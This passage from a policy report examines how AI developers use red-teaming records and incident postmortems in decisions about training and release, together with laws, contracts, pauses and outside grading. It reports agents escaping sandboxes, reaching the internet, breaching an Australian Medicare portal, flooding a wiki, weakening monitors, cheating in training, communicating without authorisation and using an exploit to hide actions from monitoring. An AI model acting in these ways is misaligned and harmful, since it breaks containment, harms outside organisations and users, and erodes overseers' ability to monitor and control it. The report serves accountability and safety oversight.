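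Federal guidance can also become binding through state law. Each of the three laws allows state officials to designate a federal law, regulation or guidance document whose incident-reporting rules are at least about as strict as the state's. If a developer then declares that it will follow the federal document instead, violating that document counts as violating state law. In California and New York the substitution covers only incident reporting, but in Illinois it can cover the whole act. Illinois therefore also requires that the federal document mandate independent audits. The White House accord probably wouldn't qualify on its own because it is voluntary.

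Texas's Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance Act, in force since January 2026, lets a company defend itself against some claims by showing that it discovered its own violation through red teaming. A company can also use this defence if it finds the violation through an internal review and substantially complies with NIST's generative AI profile or a similar framework. Texas doesn't require companies to follow the NIST profile, but the defence gives them a reason to.

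Customers can impose duties on developers through contracts. For example, a hospital buying an AI assistant to summarise patients' records could require ISO/IEC 42001 certification, a copy of the latest red-teaming record, and a postmortem within 30 days of any incident that affects patients. If the developer failed to deliver the postmortem, the hospital could cancel the contract or claim damages. A large hospital group or a government department can insist on such terms, but a small clinic usually has to accept the developer's standard contract.

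These contracts can require more than any of the three state laws, including a root cause analysis and proof that a fix worked. But they normally give rights only to the parties that sign them. If an agent escapes from a test and breaks into a company that has no contract with the developer, that company can't demand a postmortem under someone else's contract.

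## How companies use the records to decide on training and release

A law or contract can require a developer to write a red-teaming record or a postmortem, but the document's effect depends on who inside the company reads it and whether they can stop a training run or a launch.

### From a finding to a decision

Most red-team findings go to engineers and never reach the executives. In 2025, for example, AISI sent OpenAI more than a dozen detailed reports of weaknesses. OpenAI fixed some in the product, some by changing how it enforces its policies, and some by retraining classifiers (programs that detect misuse). It then reused the universal jailbreaks AISI had found to test its monitoring.

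A finding goes higher if it suggests that a model has a dangerous ability. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, the company's main safety policy, has two levels. A model at the High level needs sufficient safeguards before release, and a model at the Critical level also needs them during development. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which OpenAI (2026) published in May, applies the approach to the laws of California and the EU. Together the two documents describe this route:

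1. Staff run automated tests, with scores fixed in advance that suggest a model may have reached a new level.
2. They look for further evidence, such as red teaming by human experts or tests by outsiders.
3. The Safety Advisory Group, made up of senior leaders from several teams, recommends approval, more testing or stronger safeguards.
4. The company's leadership accepts or rejects the recommendation.
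5. OpenAI writes down why it considers the remaining risk acceptable and what could foreseeably change that.
6. It reports the results in the Model Report and publishes details in a system card.

The framework calls the decision about whether a model has crossed a threshold "holistic", so much of it depends on judgement. OpenAI says it has sometimes treated a model as having crossed a threshold because it couldn't rule that out. It did so with GPT-6 Astra on August 7, 2026, when it decided that the model might have Critical hacking abilities and extended its monitoring to all of Astra's use of tools.

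A threshold is less useful when people disagree about what it requires. In February 2026, the Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of releasing GPT-5.3-Codex without safeguards that its own framework demanded. The dispute was about whether those safeguards applied only to models with a high degree of autonomy. According to Fortune (2026), the Midas Project argued that OpenAI couldn't prove the model lacked that autonomy, and should have clarified any ambiguous rule before the release. The argument for clarifying rules beforehand is convincing even if OpenAI read its own rule correctly, because a company that decides what a rule means at launch has an interest in choosing the reading that allows the launch.

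### Who can block a release

| Company | Who reviews the evidence | Who can block a release | Who can overrule the reviewers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | A Responsible Scaling Officer | The officer and the chief executive, who decide together | The board of directors |
| OpenAI | The Safety Advisory Group | Company leadership, and a committee of the board | Company leadership |
| Google DeepMind | Internal safety and compliance councils | Unclear | Apparently executive leadership |

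The row on Anthropic reflects its 2025 policy, which the company rewrote in February 2026. The 2025 policy also sent high-risk cases to the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which elects some of the company's directors. At OpenAI, the board's Safety and Security Committee oversees leadership's decisions. Peters wrote in The Verge in 2024 that the committee could delay a launch over safety concerns. Google DeepMind's 2025 framework left "appropriate corporate governance bodies" to decide how to respond to a dangerous result and named several councils as examples.

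Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), a set of grades for AI companies, recommends that OpenAI's leadership lose its power to override the advisory group. It also finds it unclear which body at Google DeepMind could halt a release without the executives' agreement. Executives have the most reason to want a launch, but there is a case for leaving them the final say, since someone has to answer for the whole company and a committee with a veto may find it easiest to refuse. OpenAI doesn't seem to publish even the number of recommendations its leadership rejects. It could keep the override and discourage careless use of it by, for instance, publishing each rejected recommendation with the reasons.

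It is also unclear who now prepares the evidence for OpenAI's advisory group. The company dissolved its Preparedness team in August 2026 and gave its work to other groups, according to the OECD's *OpenAI Disbands AI Risk Oversight Team Amid Safety Concerns and Past Incident* (2026), an automated summary of press reports.

Companies have also weakened their promises to stop development. An early edition of METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* found conditions for halting development in all three policies it covered. By mid-2026, according to the Future of Life Institute, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had weakened or dropped pledges to pause unilaterally. Some now make a pause depend on what competitors do. OpenAI had moved in that direction by 2025, when Fortune reported that its revised framework left room to release a model with "critical risk" if a rival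 had already released a similar one.

### Three pauses and a shelved model

Despite the weaker pledges, OpenAI and Anthropic both stopped work in the summer and autumn of 2026.

| Decision | What prompted it | What stopped | How it ended |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's summer pause | The Hugging Face attack and early evidence about Astra's hacking ability | Reinforcement learning on models meant for release, for two weeks, and the largest planned run for longer | Work resumed piece by piece, and the largest run on August 28 |
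| Anthropic's summer pause | Came after its models broke into real organisations during tests | External hacking tests and riskier training environments | The training pause lasted several weeks. Anthropic doesn't seem to have announced when the external tests restarted. |
| OpenAI's September pause | An agent in training reached the internet on September 20 | Training and internal use of its most capable models | Resumed on October 1 after a red-teaming exercise |
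| GPT-6.1 Astra | Internal tests in which the model did not reliably stay within its authorised scope | The public release planned for October | AISI later tested a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra |

OpenAI announced its first pause on August 18, in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, and gave two reasons, one from each kind of record. The investigation of the Hugging Face attack had shown that OpenAI's test environments were unsafe, and early tests suggested that Astra might reach the Critical level. Heath (2026) reported in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* that OpenAI also moved staff and other resources to safety work.

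OpenAI resumed work gradually. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) describes how OpenAI assessed individual workloads before letting them resume, and moved safety research to the secured systems first. On August 26, OpenAI wrote that its largest run was still on hold while it gathered more evidence of alignment. According to its later post *Path to Astra*, the run restarted two days later. The August 26 post did not say what evidence would be enough, so readers had no standard for checking the decision.

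OpenAI published much more about the end of its September pause. Before restarting, it had teams of AI agents try to break out of the restricted environments. The agents found previously unknown flaws in open-source software and mistakes in how OpenAI had configured its own services. According to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*, these weaknesses let agents escape their sandboxes, reach the live internet and communicate across tasks meant to be separate. OpenAI fixed the weaknesses, tightened its networks and resumed training 11 days after the pause began. OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment* described this work on October 23, about three weeks after the restart.

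This is the clearest public case of a red-teaming exercise determining when training could resume. OpenAI says it found no route to the internet that agents could "trivially exploit" while hiding from its monitors. A difficult hidden route, or an easy one that the monitors would notice, could still exist. OpenAI itself ran the exercise, judged the result and decided to restart training.

Less is public about GPT-6.1 Astra. Reuters relayed The Wall Street Journal's report of the decision in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026). If the report is right, the tests worked as intended, because OpenAI gave up a planned release over behaviour that its testers had seen. But other developers would benefit from knowing how often the model acted outside its scope and what rate OpenAI would have accepted. OpenAI doesn't seem to have explained what it changed before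 GPT-6.2.

Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) announced the company's measures on August 31. Stopping external hacking tests was reasonable after the breaches. But developers also use those tests to learn what their next model can do, so a long halt could leave them with less evidence at the next release.

None of these decisions proves that a record alone changed a company's plans. Each came amid bad publicity and government pressure, and executives might have acted without the records. They did at least learn from the records which systems to stop and what to repair first.

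### From the postmortem to new tests and rules

A postmortem can also change the next round of testing. After the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI built an evaluation that measures how often a model attacks the surrounding infrastructure during ExploitGym, the hacking test in which the attack began. When the model runs with the instructions and software that ChatGPT customers get, the rate can fall by more than a factor of 100. A developer therefore can't use results from the product to judge how safely the same model will behave in a stripped-down internal test.

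OpenAI also changed its training. Its investigation found that complex cheating and unauthorised communication between agents had become more common during a training run that contributed to the main model in the attack. The company is expanding its use of graders that check how a model completed a task and reward it for stopping safely when the task is broken. During the attack, one agent dropped its objections after another agent wrote "GO". The company is also building exercises that teach models to distrust instructions from unauthorised agents.

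A developer could also stop a training run because the rate of cheating is rising. It might require a review whenever the rate doubles, well before any agent reaches another company. OpenAI has promised thresholds for intervening in training, and the two rising curves in its postmortem would be a good basis for the first ones.

The 30-minute limit for shutting down an agent after a severe alert starts when the alert reaches staff. According to Help Net Security, OpenAI aims to raise the alert within 30 minutes after a concern surfaces, so an agent could keep running for about an hour even if OpenAI met both limits. That would still be far quicker than the company's response in July. OpenAI eventually wants fully automatic shutdowns for severe cases. The monitoring adds an estimated 20% to the computing cost of the activity it covers.

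### Were the promised fixes completed?

The September incident tested both the monitoring and the shutdown rule. OpenAI reported that the alert came within the promised time. *AI*, a newsletter post relaying reporting by Fortune and Axios (Parekh, 2026), adds that staff did not manually stop the training until two and a half hours later. If the 30-minute rule applied, they should have paused the affected activity about two hours sooner. They may have cut off the agent in time to satisfy the rule and stopped the whole run later, but OpenAI would need to publish both times to show that.

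The same incident casts doubt on the promised containment. In August, OpenAI described network controls designed so that one compromised workload could not reach the internet by itself. Less than four weeks later, a configuration error let an agent reach it. The new controls may not yet have covered that environment, since OpenAI had said some upgrades were unfinished. With a dated list of completed work, readers could have checked whether a control had failed or had not yet been installed.

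Two outside groups, METR and Redwood Research, found an exploit that agents could have used to keep hundreds of their actions from being monitored. OpenAI told the groups that it had patched every weakness affecting its production safeguards, but they had not verified the fixes, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). The public evidence shows that OpenAI did a lot of repair work, but at least one important set of fixes still lacked an outside check in late October. Anthropic's clearest completed action was adding a new hacking exercise to its standard tests, though a developer can add a test without fixing the behaviour it measures.

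### OpenAI's disclosure scheme

On September 4, 2026, outside researchers revealed that OpenAI's agents had filled the German software wiki with messages. The next day, OpenAI acknowledged that it had not disclosed the episode and promised a framework for reporting such behaviour, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026). The acknowledgement came about nine weeks after the last edit that the researchers counted.

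OpenAI treated the Hugging Face attack as a security incident and the wiki episode more like a research finding. The Next Web's *OpenAI confirms the wiki incident and promises a disclosure framework within weeks* accepts this distinction, but cites a Reuters report that OpenAI's leaders had known about the wiki for weeks. An OpenAI spokesperson denied that lawyers had discouraged an investigation. Gizmodo's *OpenAI Says It Wants to Create a Standard* quotes OpenAI as writing that it was "past time for us to define standards". The Next Web points out that OpenAI had already signed the EU's Code of Practice, a standard that sets deadlines for serious incidents.

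The scheme followed later in September, starting with six incidents. Its reported targets are 6 and 12 business days, close to the Code's 5 and 15 calendar days. The Code's reports go to regulators, so a public scheme is still useful.

Two later disclosures give some idea of how well OpenAI has kept to it. The agent that reached the internet on Sunday, September 20, was public knowledge by September 26, after five business days. OpenAI took longer to publish its account of the two agents that weakened its monitoring systems, which appeared on October 20 after incidents in early October. Readers need to know which event starts the count to judge whether this met the targets. If the count starts on the day of the incident, the account took between seven and 13 business days, too long for the shorter target and close to the limit of the longer one. If it starts when OpenAI confirmed what had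 happened, the company may have met both.

Tyler Johnston, who founded the Midas Project, told Fortune (2026) that the US transparency laws passed so far wouldn't cover events like these, and that voluntary disclosure has its limits. He would prefer to expand the laws. OpenAI's scheme partly supports his argument, since the company wrote it only after outsiders had found the wiki and can change the targets at any time.

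### The late notice about Australia's Medicare portal

OpenAI's agents also breached an Australian government website, a portal for the public health insurance scheme Medicare. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese said the breach involved databases run by the national healthcare system, according to Parekh. OpenAI notified the Australian government late.

Part of such a delay can be unavoidable, because OpenAI is searching months of old activity and will often discover an incident long after it happened. Sam Altman, its chief executive, has said that the review is slower than the company would have liked. But once staff have good reason to think that an agent entered a government system, any further wait is the company's choice. Parekh's account doesn't separate the time before that point from the time after it. OpenAI could do so by publishing when the agents entered, when its search flagged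 the activity, when a person confirmed it and when the government learned of it.

A victim needs a private warning before the incident is made public, so public disclosure targets don't solve this problem. The agency has to preserve its logs, revoke any stolen credentials and find out whose records the agents saw. It can't do this if the logs expire before the warning arrives. The deadlines in the EU and the three US states wouldn't have helped either, because they apply to reports made to those governments' own authorities.

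A company has reason to check its findings before it notifies a government, because a review of this size will produce false alarms, and an agency that receives 20 of them may ignore the next notice. For health records, though, a false alarm seems much less harmful than a month without notice. OpenAI could send a short preliminary warning with its level of confidence, then confirm or withdraw it within a few days.

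Sometimes a company can't warn the people affected. Parekh also reports that OpenAI's agents posted 53 images from ChatGPT users on image-hosting sites. The company said it had worked to remove most of the images but couldn't notify the users.

### Choosing which incidents get a postmortem

Axios reported in September that OpenAI, Anthropic and outside researchers were examining tens of thousands of episodes. As Parekh summarises it, these include agents escaping sandboxes, hijacking websites and trying to get around their monitors. Some happened during red teaming, and others affected the outside world.

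No company can thoroughly investigate 20,000 incidents. METR used roughly $400,000 in computing credits to investigate the Hugging Face attack, and at that rate 20,000 investigations would cost $8 billion. Even writing a one-page postmortem for each incident, at two hours apiece, would take 20 people a year.

A good rule would require a separate postmortem whenever an agent affected an outsider, got past a safeguard that was supposed to hold, or tried to deceive people. The company could group the remaining episodes by how they happened and write one postmortem for each group, including the number of episodes. This would work better than choosing episodes by the amount of harm they caused. The first message on the agents' board in May harmed nobody, but it showed that a safeguard had failed.

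Someone also has to check the episodes the company dismisses, especially if a model did the sorting. Suppose reviewers read 300 of 20,000 dismissed episodes at random and find nothing serious. By the 3/n rule, up to 1% of the dismissed episodes, or about 200, could still be serious. To lower that number to ten, the reviewers would have to read about 6,000. A company might reasonably decide to read fewer, but it should publish the sample size along with its claim that the dismissed episodes were minor.

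For common, minor misbehaviour, a rate is more useful than thousands of short reports. The system card for Anthropic's Opus 5.5 gives figures for how often the model did things the company considered unusual or problematic. If every system card includes the same kind of figure, readers can see whether a fix has made the behaviour rarer.

### How outsiders grade the companies

Two studies have graded company practice. For its summer 2026 index, the Future of Life Institute collected public documents and survey answers about nine companies up to June 3. Seven experts used 37 indicators to grade the companies in six areas on a scale from 0 to 4.3, and the institute averaged their grades.

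| Company | Overall grade | Score | Safety framework | Governance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | 2.66 | B- | B |
| OpenAI | C | 2.28 | C+ | C |
| Google DeepMind | C | 2.01 | C | C- |
| Meta | D+ | 1.32 | C- | D+ |
| Z.ai | D- | 0.88 | D- | F |
| Alibaba Cloud | D- | 0.87 | D- | D- |
| xAI | F | 0.65 | D | F |
| DeepSeek | F | 0.47 | F | F |
| Mistral | F | 0.33 | F | F |

The experts chose their own weights and their individual grades are confidential, so small differences between companies mean little. The index also ranked OpenAI first in risk assessment, largely for the breadth of its tests and its work with outside testers. When the index stopped collecting evidence, OpenAI's agents had already been using their message board for three weeks. The index mainly measured how widely companies test their models, and a company can test widely but still run the tests unsafely.

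The other study covers only what companies have promised. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, rated 12 frameworks on 65 weighted criteria, many of them adapted from aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest with 34%, Cohere lowest with 8%, and the median was 18%. These scores are low, but the standard is demanding and the industry is young. A company that adopted the best existing practice on every criterion would score 54%, so companies could improve a lot by copying one another.

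The largest gap was in governance, where the best practices together scored 75% and the median score was 20%. Seven of the 12 companies scored zero on internal audit. The median score for having an executive in charge of risk was also zero, and only Anthropic described such a position in detail. Most frameworks used phrases such as "may consider" for serious steps like pausing development, which makes it hard to show that a company broke a commitment.

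OpenAI's newer framework has the same problem with postmortems. Under it, an incident investigation includes finding the root cause, but OpenAI "may also conduct a retrospective if needed" to record lessons and deal with unfinished actions. The company could therefore skip the written review and still comply with its own framework. Stelling and colleagues scored the text of frameworks, and companies may do more or less than the text requires. OpenAI's long report on Hugging Face is an example of a company doing more.

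### Safety cases before large training runs

OpenAI has proposed requiring a safety case before a large training run. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines a safety case as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe in a given setting, and traces the practice to safety-critical industries. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) argues that developers should be able to explain why their systems are safe enough to develop as well as to release. A safety case would require the developer to give reasons to start, whereas staff under current frameworks often look for reasons to stop.

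Red-teaming records and incident postmortems could both supply evidence for a safety case. Suppose OpenAI had needed one before it resumed its hacking tests on July 7. The case's main claim would have been that agents couldn't reach the internet or one another. OpenAI could have supported this with the rebuilt package store and a red-team test of it. It would also have had to explain the June 27 alert and the message board, which both contradicted the claim. The leaders who restarted the tests didn't know about the board, so requiring a safety case would have helped only if it had made someone search the earlier alerts.

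A safety case is harder to make before training than before release. Stelling and colleagues list three usual arguments: the model lacks the dangerous ability, safeguards would contain it, or it is unlikely to attempt harm. Before a run, the developer can only predict the model's abilities and intentions from earlier models. It can already test the safeguards, so the case would have to rely mostly on them. The developer would also need to update the case during the run and say in advance which results would end the training. Regulators would have to define what counts as a large run, since the Hugging Face attack came mainly from a research model that OpenAI never meant to release.

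The quality of a safety case depends on whether its authors are willing to find the system unsafe. In 2006, a British Nimrod patrol aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan and crashed, killing all 14 people on board. An official review by the lawyer Charles Haddon-Cave found that the aircraft's safety case was full of errors and that the people responsible for it had assumed the Nimrod was safe because it had flown successfully for 30 years. An AI developer whose previous runs ended without a known incident could easily make the same assumption.
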